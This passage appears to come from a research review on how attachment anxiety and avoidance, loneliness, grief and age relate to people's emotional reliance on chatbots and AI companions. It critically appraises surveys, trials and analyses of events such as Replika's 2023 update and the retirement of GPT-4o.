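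The closest comparison is the .44 that Wang and colleagues found for sharing struggles more easily with ChatGPT. The gap probably isn't due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (roughly .31 to .55 and .05 to .25) do not overlap. Age doesn't explain it well either, because Greenwood and Shang found no sign that the association differed between their two age groups. A more plausible explanation is that Wang and colleagues studied frequent users who were willing to hand over their chat histories. People who rarely use a chatbot have little chance to become emotionally engaged with it, however anxious they are.

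### How anxious people write to ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to export their ChatGPT histories, some of which went back three years. They dropped very short histories and those not mainly in English, which left 105 people. To avoid analyzing pasted homework and code, they kept only the 19,930 short messages. A program then counted words in psychological categories, and the researchers averaged the results for each person so that heavy users would not count more than others.

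People with higher attachment anxiety used more emotional words (r = .31), both positive ones such as "love" and negative ones such as "hurt". They also used more words such as "I" and "my" (r = .28), more language about the future (r = .28) and more words about other people. None of the correlations with avoidance remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

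Neither anxiety nor avoidance was associated with how much people wrote. Anxiety correlated at .05 with the number of messages and .07 with the total number of words, and avoidance at .08 and .10. With 105 people, a correlation of .05 is compatible with a true value from about −.14 to .24, so a modest link could exist, and it would be hard to detect in a sample made up entirely of frequent users. But Greenwood and Shang, whose sample included occasional users, also found no link between anxiety and frequency of use. A company that looked for anxious users by counting messages would probably miss most of them.

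Wang and colleagues read 100 messages from highly anxious users and 100 from highly avoidant ones, leaving out people who scored high on both. Both groups mostly wanted help with homework or technical problems (59% of the anxious group's messages and 77% of the avoidant group's). Thirteen of the anxious users' messages counted as self-expression, including "Can you please love me?" and "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it". Seven of the avoidant users' messages did too, but some were hardly emotional, such as one in which the user asked what they would look like as a Ghibli character. Each set of 100 came from only ten people, so a few messages from one person could account for the difference in self-expression.

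Wang and colleagues argue that the emotional wording shows up even in routine requests, but their method can't establish this. They averaged across all of a person's short messages, so a few conversations about a breakup could raise the average even if the same person's homework questions read like everyone else's. Comparing only the homework questions would settle this. It would also help show whether a chatbot could infer a user's attachment style from ordinary text, which would raise privacy problems.

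### Problematic use and anthropomorphism

None of these results shows that anxious people have trouble controlling their use. *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Heng and Zhang, 2025) addressed this more directly with a spring 2024 survey of 504 Chinese users of conversational AI, whose average age was about 22. The questionnaire covered attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the AI, the tendency to anthropomorphize ("I think AI is alive") and problematic use ("I tried to reduce my use of CAI [conversational AI] but was unsuccessful").

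Anxiety correlated with problematic use at .48. The average score for problematic use was 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most participants did not have serious problems. The link with anxiety depended heavily on anthropomorphism. Heng and Zhang's coefficients imply that each extra point of anxiety went with 0.10 more points of problematic use among people one standard deviation below average on anthropomorphism, and 0.42 more among people one standard deviation above average. This may be because an anxious person who regards a chatbot as a program gets little reassurance from being told that it cares.

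Heng and Zhang report that anxiety did not predict problematic use when anthropomorphism was low. That result leaves out the part of the link that runs through emotional attachment to the AI. Anxious people tended to be more attached to the AI, and more attached people reported more problematic use. Heng and Zhang attribute 38.7% of the total to this indirect route, but the share calculated from their coefficients is about two thirds for someone with average anthropomorphism (0.445 × 0.384 = 0.171, out of 0.260).

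Emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at .80, so the two questionnaires may largely measure the same thing, which makes the indirect route less informative. It is also unclear whether anthropomorphism is a separate condition that makes anxiety riskier or whether anxiety encourages it. The two correlated at .48, and Heng and Zhang suggest that later studies test the second possibility.

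The study didn't measure avoidance, so it can't show whether most of the problematic use occurs among anxious people who want closeness or among those who also fear it.

Two other studies link anthropomorphism to dependence. *Attachment, Anthropomorphism and Usage Frequency in the context of Relational Dependence*, a student thesis from Dublin Business School, covers 149 frequent users of general-purpose models. Anxious attachment predicted relational dependence (standardized coefficient .24), and seeing the model as humanlike predicted it somewhat more strongly (.33).

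The larger study, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 666 adults recruited through Chinese communities of companion-app users. Seeing the companion as humanlike correlated with problematic emotional dependence at .56. Attachment anxiety was only weakly related to dependence, at about .2, well below the .48 that Heng and Zhang found for problematic use.

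Anxiety mattered more in combination with how the app made people feel. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to be more dependent on the companion if interacting with it made them feel free to be themselves, connected and capable, and that this association was stronger among more anxious users. The difference was small, and the researchers tested for it only in an exploratory analysis. If later studies confirm it, the anxious users most at risk of dependence would be those who benefit most from the companion in these ways.

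Part of the .56 comes from overlap between the questions on the two scales. The anthropomorphism scale covers whether the companion can understand the user's emotions and the subtle meanings in what the user says, and the dependence scale covers whether the companion "really understands me as a person". People who feel understood by the app will score higher on both scales, whether or not they can stop using it.

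### Loneliness and age among companion-app users

People who use companion apps every day may differ from those who use ChatGPT for homework. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users, mostly from online Replika communities. Their average age was 37, and more than half talked to their companion several times a day. The survey measured loneliness, attachment anxiety, attachment avoidance, and intimacy with the companion, using statements such as "My AI companion cares deeply for me".

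Lonelier users reported slightly more intimacy overall (standardized coefficient of .13), but the association differed by attachment style. The table shows the change in intimacy associated with each extra point of loneliness, both measured on seven-point scales.

| Attachment style | Approximate number of users | Change in intimacy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 153 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.02 |
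| Anxious | 50 | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.27 |
| Avoidant | 28 | 0.37 | 0.06 to 0.69 |
| Anxious-avoidant | 46 | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.47 |

The association was strongest among avoidant users, which is surprising because they usually keep their distance when they need support. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that an AI companion feels safer because the user controls it and doesn't have to give anything in return.

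The study had only about 28 avoidant users, and the interval for them overlaps widely with the one for anxious users, so it doesn't show that the two groups differ. The apparent decline in intimacy among lonely secure users, which the paper calls a paradox, could be due to chance. The results describe how closely loneliness and intimacy go together within each attachment style, not whether avoidant users are closer to their companions than other users are.

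Ciriello and colleagues say they used a median split, but about 65% of their participants, rather than half, counted as low in anxiety and 73% as low in avoidance, so the cutoffs were probably not the sample medians. Different cutoffs would put some people in different groups, and with only 28 avoidant users, moving even a few could change the results.

Older users reported more intimacy than younger ones. The coefficient of 0.022 per year implies that a 60-year-old would score about 0.8 points higher than a 25-year-old on the seven-point scale, all else equal. *Attached to the Algorithm* (Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) found that younger adults reported more companion-like dependence on language models. The two results are compatible because the studies sampled different groups. Zapf and colleagues surveyed faculty, staff and students who had used a language model for any purpose,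 and young people in such a group may be more open to treating it as company. A 60-year-old who has joined a Replika forum is unusual for that age and probably joined because the companion matters to them.

### Why results for avoidance conflict

*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual review, cites research in which both anxious and avoidant people were more likely to engage emotionally with generative AI. The evidence on avoidance is mixed, however. Wang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users and found that avoidance was unrelated to emotional engagement and was associated with less trust and a weaker sense of having benefited from the technology. Zapf and colleagues, by contrast, found that people high in avoidance depended on language models the most for tasks and decisions.

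Attachment theory predicts that avoidant people's distrust of support should make them wary of a chatbot that offers comfort. But it also predicts that their dislike of what usually comes with human support, such as having to open up, owing something in return or seeming needy, could draw them to a chatbot, which involves none of these. If the two tendencies are about equally strong, they could cancel out and produce a coefficient close to zero, like the .01 for emotional engagement, even though some avoidant people confide in ChatGPT readily and others would never consider it.

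*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports interviews with seven undergraduates who were in romantic relationships and used ChatGPT at least two or three times a week. Three described themselves as secure, three as avoidant and one as a mixture of the two. One avoidant student liked not having to worry about saying the wrong thing or hurting the AI's feelings. Another student said they might use it "as a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable". A secure student called it "more like a tool" for organizing thoughts and wouldn't use it to replace conversations with a partner.

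These accounts show how avoidance could lead someone to a chatbot, but they don't measure how often it does. The students chose their own attachment style after hearing a short description of the theory and before answering the questions about AI. Someone who has just said they avoid closeness may describe their use of ChatGPT to match. None of the seven identified as anxious, so we can't tell from the interviews whether anxious students would have given similar answers.

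Avoidant people may respond better to practical help than to emotional support from a chatbot, as they do with a partner. If so, they should be comfortable using a chatbot to draft an awkward email or think through a decision, but less comfortable being told that their feelings are valid. That would explain why Zapf and colleagues found avoidance associated mainly with reliance on the model for tasks.

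It doesn't explain why the avoidant users in the study by Wang and colleagues felt that they gained less from ChatGPT. They may play down their reliance on it, as avoidant people often play down their need for others. An avoidant student could check every decision with ChatGPT and still deny that it had made her more capable. The difference could also come from the samples, since one consisted of young people who used ChatGPT heavily and the other included university faculty and staff.

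In Zapf and colleagues' study, the people most dependent on language models as companions were those high in both anxiety and avoidance. This makes sense, because someone who wants closeness but expects to be hurt has a particular reason to like a partner that can't reject them. But sorting people into styles may exaggerate the role of avoidance. When the two dimensions are correlated, as they were in Fraley's online sample, people high in both usually have higher anxiety scores than people high only in anxiety. The anxious-avoidant group could then be the most dependent even if avoidance contributed nothing. A regression on the two scores, like the one Wang and colleagues ran, avoids this problem.

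An experiment could test whether avoidant people like chatbots because chatbots make no emotional demands. Researchers could have a chatbot give everyone the same practical advice but ask only half of them how they feel. If the explanation is right, avoidant participants should enjoy the chatbot less when it asks about their feelings, and stop using it sooner.

### Which comes first?

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 peer-reviewed papers on engagement with conversational AI, 22 of which reported original research on its correlates or effects. Yan concluded that insecure attachment, loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem all tend to accompany heavier engagement or dependence, but that nobody has shown which comes first. He rated 16 of the 22 studies as weak evidence on that question and the other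 six as moderate. Yan worked alone and kept no full record of his searches, so others can't check whether he missed relevant papers, but his conclusion doesn't depend on having found them all.

Attachment anxiety could lead people to seek comfort from a chatbot. Chatbot use could also increase attachment anxiety, if someone who gets used to a chatbot's endless patience starts to find a partner's ordinary lapses alarming. Or something else could cause both. For example, a student whose girlfriend has just left him will probably score higher than usual on fear of abandonment, and may also spend the week talking to ChatGPT about her. A survey that week would record him as an anxious, emotionally engaged user, although he may have been neither a month earlier.

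In Liu and colleagues' sample, loneliness correlated with attachment anxiety at about .6 after allowing for measurement error. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Heng and Zhang controlled for loneliness, so some of what they attribute to anxiety may be due to it. Greenwood and Shang measured both but analyzed them separately, so their study doesn't show whether anxiety has an effect apart from loneliness.

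Self-reports can also make associations look stronger than they are. People who tend to agree with statements will agree both that they fear abandonment and that ChatGPT understands them, and people in a low mood may give gloomier answers throughout. The chat logs help because word counts don't depend on how people describe their own use, although the attachment scores were still self-reported. The correlations between anxiety and emotional wording were around .3, somewhat lower than the .40 for self-reported engagement but still well above zero.

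To find out which comes first, researchers would need to measure attachment and loneliness before people start using a chatbot regularly, and several times as they continue. This is getting harder because more young adults have already used one. Trials don't require participants who are new to chatbots, and in one trial, discussed later, the benefit people got from a chatbot varied with their attachment style.

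## Does talking to a chatbot ease loneliness or deepen it?

People usually feel less lonely just after talking to a friendly chatbot, but after two or three weeks of daily conversations, they are on average about as lonely as people who kept a journal or played word games instead. Over a year, people who turn to chatbots more for company go on to report slightly more emotional isolation, but nobody has shown that the chatbots cause it.

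There are two main hypotheses about how chatbots affect a person's social life. The compensation hypothesis holds that a chatbot supplies missing company, so it should help most when someone has few people to talk to. The displacement hypothesis holds that a chatbot takes time and attention away from other people, so heavy users should see others less and become lonelier. Each could be true of different users. A widower who would otherwise have spent the evening alone loses no human company by talking to a chatbot, but a student who skips dinner with her flatmates to talk to one does.

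### After one conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one of five activities. The chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-3, played a talkative companion named Jessie. Some participants were told that Jessie was a person, and the table includes only the 37% of them who believed it.

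| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Talking to the chatbot and talking to another participant each reduced loneliness by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper also concludes that the chatbot worked better than YouTube, but the evidence for this is weak. Loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the chatbot, and the reported test results imply a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The do-nothing condition is also an odd baseline, since participants had to sit for 15 minutes without a device, a person or a pet.

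A larger experiment with 1,381 people gives better evidence that the style of conversation matters. It compared three chatbots that ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. After 15 minutes, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant that avoided emotional replies. Loneliness did not fall with a chatbot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Participants also felt more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25). Most general-purpose assistants are warmer than the one tested, so the gap between a companion app and ChatGPT is probably smaller.

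Asking people how lonely they are immediately before and after a chat may prompt them to report an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they asked only afterwards. According to the abstract of the published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the benefit remained, and neither distraction nor the chance to talk about oneself was enough to explain it.

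### After weeks of use

The relief seems to wear off by the next day. In a one-week experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 314 people talked to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported their loneliness once a day. Chatting lowered average loneliness from 36.6 beforehand to 30.7 afterward. But the 36.6 was no lower than the control group's typical scores (37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5). Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster in the chatbot group. De Freitas and colleagues call the reductions "momentary" in the published abstract.

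Longer trials, which measured loneliness separately from any one conversation, found no lasting benefit. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they texted a chatbot every day, texted a first-year student they didn't know, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted another student and by around 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

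UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. But students were more likely to return the empathy when texting a person, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. Another, simpler explanation is that a student who texts a classmate for two weeks gains an acquaintance on campus, whom they might meet for coffee.

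Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in their sense of belonging and satisfaction with their social lives. But with fewer than 80 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a lasting effect as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues found after a single chat.

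After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, though the difference was gone by day 21. If Replika had satisfied people's need for company, as the compensation hypothesis assumes, that wish should have weakened. There was no sign of such weakening, which is also one way a chatbot might displace friends.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends (the correlation was .71 by the end of the study). But seeing Replika as humanlike was unrelated to scores on the questionnaire about belonging and social life. People's impressions of how a companion has affected their relationships may therefore be a poor guide to its effects.

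Both trials used chatbots built for friendly conversation, and neither selected participants for loneliness. In a trial discussed later, lonely students did benefit from a chatbot designed for therapy.

### The four-week study by MIT and OpenAI

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a longer and much larger trial than either of these. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). They measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

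Neither the mode nor the type of topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. This is somewhat reassuring, since an expressive voice and personal topics could plausibly strengthen a bond. But participants used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, so we can't infer much about people who talk to one for hours. The researchers also didn't vary how relationship-seeking the model's behavior was, although a later trial did.

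The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small advantages for voice over text after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because the mode itself affected use, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who spends six minutes a day on text may be unusually keen on the chatbot, while six minutes is about average for the expressive voice. The adjusted comparison may therefore be between different kinds of people, which randomization was meant to prevent.

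Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end of the month, showed more problematic use and socialized less, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier scores on each measure. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the mode and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

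Suppose a woman's closest friend moves away in the second week of the study. She will probably be lonelier by the fourth week, and she may talk to ChatGPT more in the meantime. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't account for this, because her friend hadn't left yet. To find out whether longer use does harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use as well, for example by limiting half the participants to five minutes a day and asking the other half to use it for thirty.

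The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did socializing, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Participants also filled in the Adult Attachment Scale. In an exploratory analysis, those with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached to others were lonelier at the end (coefficient .11). Emotional dependence on the chatbot was instead associated with trust in it. The attachment result is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate anxiety from avoidance. It also can't show whether these people would have been less lonely without ChatGPT.

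### Over a year

Trials rarely last long enough to show what happens over many months, so researchers also survey the same people repeatedly. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants reported every four months how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys.

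To find out which comes first, researchers can use a cross-lagged model, which in its simplest form has two equations:

isolation later = a × isolation now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use later = c × chatbot use now + d × isolation now

The coefficient b shows whether, among people who are equally isolated now, those who use chatbots more are more isolated four months later. The coefficient d shows whether, among people who use chatbots equally now, the more isolated ones use them more later. If isolated people turn to chatbots and the chatbots have no effect on their isolation, d should be positive and b zero.

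Folk and Dunn found that loneliness predicted more chatbot use and that chatbot use predicted more loneliness. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and similar in size, but he cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could increase both.

Cross-lagged models don't rule out such changes as an explanation. A man whose health is slowly declining may turn to a chatbot in March because he goes out less, and feel more isolated in July because he hardly goes out at all. The chatbot use came first but didn't cause the isolation. Folk and Dunn accounted for several major life events, including breakups, relocations and new relationships, but other changes could still have affected the results. Stable traits such as shyness are a less likely explanation, because they describe their findings in terms of increases in use and isolation.

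Another problem is that Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. Two people may give the same answer although one is more isolated. That person may use a chatbot more now and also report more isolation four months later, which would make b positive even if the chatbot had no effect. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. Imprecise measurement of isolation could produce this pattern.

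Dunn offers another explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She regards social connection as a more stable part of how people see themselves, so she would expect a chatbot to affect it less than it affects feelings of isolation. Both explanations are plausible. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because only the first result appeared with both measures. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

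### Do chatbots take time from other people?

None of this shows that chatbots displace human contact, since people could become lonelier without seeing their friends any less. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for displacement more directly among users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and other invented personas. They surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using chatbots.

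How intensively people used the app at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. At the follow-up, however, more intensive users spent less time with others in person (standardized coefficient −.17), and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

Taken at face value, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that reduced in-person contact explains only about a quarter of the link between intensity of chatbot use and lower well-being. The association through in-person contact is −.02, and the remaining association is −.06. These estimates don't support their conclusion that reduced contact mainly explains the link. The remaining association isn't statistically significant (p = .07), but that doesn't show that it is zero.

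The study also measured in-person contact only at the follow-up. Some users may have dropped their friends for the app, as the displacement hypothesis predicts, while others may have lost touch with friends first and then turned to the app, as the compensation hypothesis suggests. Distinguishing the two would require measuring contact at the start of the study as well.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used public posts instead of questionnaires to compare changes in what companion users wrote with changes in what similar non-users wrote. Users' posts came to express more loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but they also focused more on other people. That increased focus on others is hard to reconcile with the idea that companions simply replace human contact, although writing about people isn't the same as spending time with them.

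### People with few human ties

The best support for compensation comes from *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. About 39% of them used AI for company. These users were less lonely than non-users, and the difference was largest among people with the fewest friends and relatives to rely on. The table gives the difference on the three-question loneliness scale, which usually runs from 3 to 9, adjusted for health, household and other circumstances.

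| Strength of human ties | Loneliness of users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Weak (lower quartile) | −1.61 |
| Average (median) | −1.14 |
| Strong (upper quartile) | −0.67 |

The compensation hypothesis predicts this, but the survey took place only once and the participants were not a random sample. The loneliest people with few ties may never have tried a chatbot, perhaps because they had nobody to show them how. In that case, users would be less lonely than non-users even if the chatbot had no effect on their loneliness.

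Other surveys, however, link chatbot use to greater loneliness or poorer well-being. In an online survey of nearly 3,300 people aged 18 to 74, described by the Hamburg Center for Health Economics (HCHE, 2025), those who had personal conversations with an AI tool at least once a week were lonelier and more isolated than those who never did. This could be because lonely people seek out chatbots, as Folk and Dunn found. In another study, described by PhillyVoice, intense chatbot use was associated with poorer well-being among people with smaller offline networks, the same group that seemed to benefit most in Guangzhou.

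These studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. The Guangzhou survey compared people who used AI for company with people who didn't, whereas the study of offline networks measured how intensely people used it. Among the 168 users in Guangzhou, loneliness was 0.75 points higher for each additional point on the scale of emotional dependence on the AI, even at the same frequency of use. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes likewise found in a survey of 404 regular companion-chatbot users that usage did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use and social network size did.

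A chatbot could also increase human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Neither hypothesis covers this case, because the chatbot helped people talk to someone else instead of keeping them company.

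Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. The compensation hypothesis is mainly about them, but the trials by Li, Guingrich and Graziano, and Fang and colleagues did not specifically recruit them. Dunn's colleagues tested students surrounded by potential friends, and participants in the MIT and OpenAI study began with an average loneliness of only 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving isolated adults a chatbot for several months and tracking both how lonely they felt and how often they saw other people would test both hypotheses.

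## How do grief, social anxiety and youth affect reliance on chatbots?

Grief, social anxiety and youth can each lead people to rely on a chatbot for reasons other than insecure attachment. A widow who trusted her husband completely may turn to a chatbot because he has died. A socially anxious man may be close to his wife and still prefer asking a chatbot to asking a colleague. A fourteen-year-old may be secure and sociable but not yet have the settled friendships that adults rely on. There is less evidence on these groups than on attachment, and most of it comes from interviews, online posts and one-time surveys.

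### How attachment style shapes mourning

Attachment theory treats grief as the attachment system's response to the permanent loss of an attachment figure. *The Relationship Between Adult Attachment and Complicated Grief* (Russ, Stopa and Sivyer, 2022) describes how people usually go through protest, yearning and despair, after which most gradually return to ordinary life while keeping a symbolic relationship with the person who died. They visit the grave, wear a father's watch or ask themselves what he would have said. Continuing bonds theory holds that such a relationship is a normal part of mourning and can help people cope.

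Around 10–20% of bereaved people have complicated or prolonged grief, which is intense grief that lasts beyond about six months and disrupts daily life. Bowlby expected insecure attachment to disturb mourning. He thought anxiously attached people would mourn chronically, because their attachment system keeps driving them to search for the dead person, while avoidant people would mourn late, because they suppress painful thoughts that return when they are under strain.

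The evidence fits the first prediction better than the second. Russ and colleagues reviewed 22 studies with 5,149 participants, and higher attachment anxiety was associated with more severe symptoms in 14 of the 15 studies that measured it. Results for avoidance were less consistent, and both links are modest. *The Role of Unfinished Business* (Tang, Huang and Yang, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which grief correlated .28 with anxiety and .21 with avoidance, so they explain about 8% and 4% of the variation in grief. In one study in Russ and colleagues' review, anxiety no longer predicted complicated grief once the researchers accounted for social support and loneliness. Anxious mourners may therefore do worse partly because they have fewer people to support them.

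Tang and colleagues surveyed 206 bereaved Chinese adults twice, three months apart. How anxious or avoidant people had been toward the person who died did not directly predict their later grief once the researchers accounted for their earlier grief. On average the death was already 16 months in the past, so attachment may have affected grief before the study began. People with more "unfinished business", meaning unfulfilled wishes or unresolved conflicts with the dead person, reported more grief at the second survey. But the researchers measured both in that survey, so unfinished business may prolong grief, or grief may make people dwell on unfinished business. If unfinished business does prolong grief, a chatbot that plays the dead person could help by letting the mourner say what they never said.

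### Talking to a simulation of the dead

Some mourners confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, and others have it play the person who died. Undark (2024) reports that a researcher named Xygkou and her colleagues interviewed 10 mourners, five of whom used a simulation of the dead person. Most talked to their chatbots for less than a year, and Xygkou said most used them as a "transitional stage" while grief was at its worst.

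Simulations of dead people, often called griefbots or deadbots, don't require a special product. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used one for at least a month, and 17 of them used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant. They valued having somewhere private to grieve. When one woman tried talking to a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend told her she had to move forward. Another participant compared the chatbot to a crutch "that can support me for a moment". A third felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the simulated grandmother felt like being forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real.

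Users also shaped the simulation to suit themselves. They left out family secrets and corrected replies that sounded wrong. One man attributed the chatbot's forgetfulness to his uncle's old age. Over time, the simulated person tended to become an idealized version of the actual person, and new "memories" made with the chatbot began to blur with real ones.

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports that some Character.AI users fear this too, while another saw little difference between talking to a chatbot version of a dead person and the old custom of talking at gravesides. Both reflect a wish to talk to the dead person, but a mourner at a grave imagines the replies from memory, whereas a chatbot produces sentences that the person never said and might never have said.

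Li and Lan's sample leaves out anyone who tried a simulation, found it upsetting and stopped within a month. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 16 bereaved adults try two simulations for about 20 minutes each. A researcher passed messages between the participant and GPT-4. One simulation spoke as the dead person ("I miss you"), and the other spoke about them ("She loved going to the beach with you").

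Participants generally found the first-person version both more comforting and riskier. One said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad", while another preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real". Many participants still addressed the third-person narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa". Presenting a simulation as only a narrator may therefore do little to help mourners keep an emotional distance from it.

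Several participants feared that they or others would come to depend on such a chatbot. One thought her brother could become addicted to asking why their grandmother had died. But these were predictions made after a single session. Ten of the 16 participants had chosen a grandparent, and only two had lost the person within the past year, so the study provides little evidence about people who recently lost a spouse.

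The wider literature doesn't establish whether simulations help. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, a systematic review of 30 articles, lists reductions in grief and depressive symptoms among the benefits. But the review also covers online therapy, support groups and memorials, which may account for those reductions.

Neither Li and Lan nor Manning and colleagues report their participants' attachment styles, so we can't tell from these studies who is most at risk. In theory, it should be anxious mourners, because they already find it hard to stop searching for the dead person, and a simulation that answers at any hour could reward the search. Avoidant mourners could benefit if suppressing grief is what delays it, since a man who can't cry in front of his sister may be able to cry while talking to a chatbot.

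### When the chatbot itself is lost

People can also grieve for a chatbot. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for all users. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version.

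De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts on Replika forums rose from about 23 to about 141 a day, and positive posts rose from about 24 to about 60. Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the season and ordinary dislike of updates don't explain the reaction.

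De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that Replika and various other things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favorite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favorite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn the app less. This suggests that by "mourn" they meant more than annoyance, though people often predict their own reactions badly, and the users were recruited from Replika's official forums.

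De Freitas and colleagues propose that users mourn because the companion no longer seems to be the same individual. If so, users should be hurt more when a companion suddenly turns cold than when they lose a feature that doesn't affect the relationship. The two effects are hard to separate in this case because users lost a paid feature and felt rejected by a partner at the same time.

The second case involved a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and restored it within days after protests. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire the model permanently, and it did so on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that is many people in a service as large as ChatGPT. It also acknowledged that some of them preferred the model's warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported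 that users objected to the final retirement partly because they found the newer model cold.

A 2026 study by De Freitas's team, described by Boles, compared Reddit posts in the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forums and 15% in the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". Such phrases don't establish a diagnosis. The size of the shift depends on the method, since the earlier analysis found that the daily share of negative posts on Replika rose by only about 11 percentage points. Both studies counted posts rather than people, so the share could rise because contented users stopped posting or unhappy ones posted more often.

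Grief was only one reaction to losing GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, such as friendship or companionship, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that described the loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

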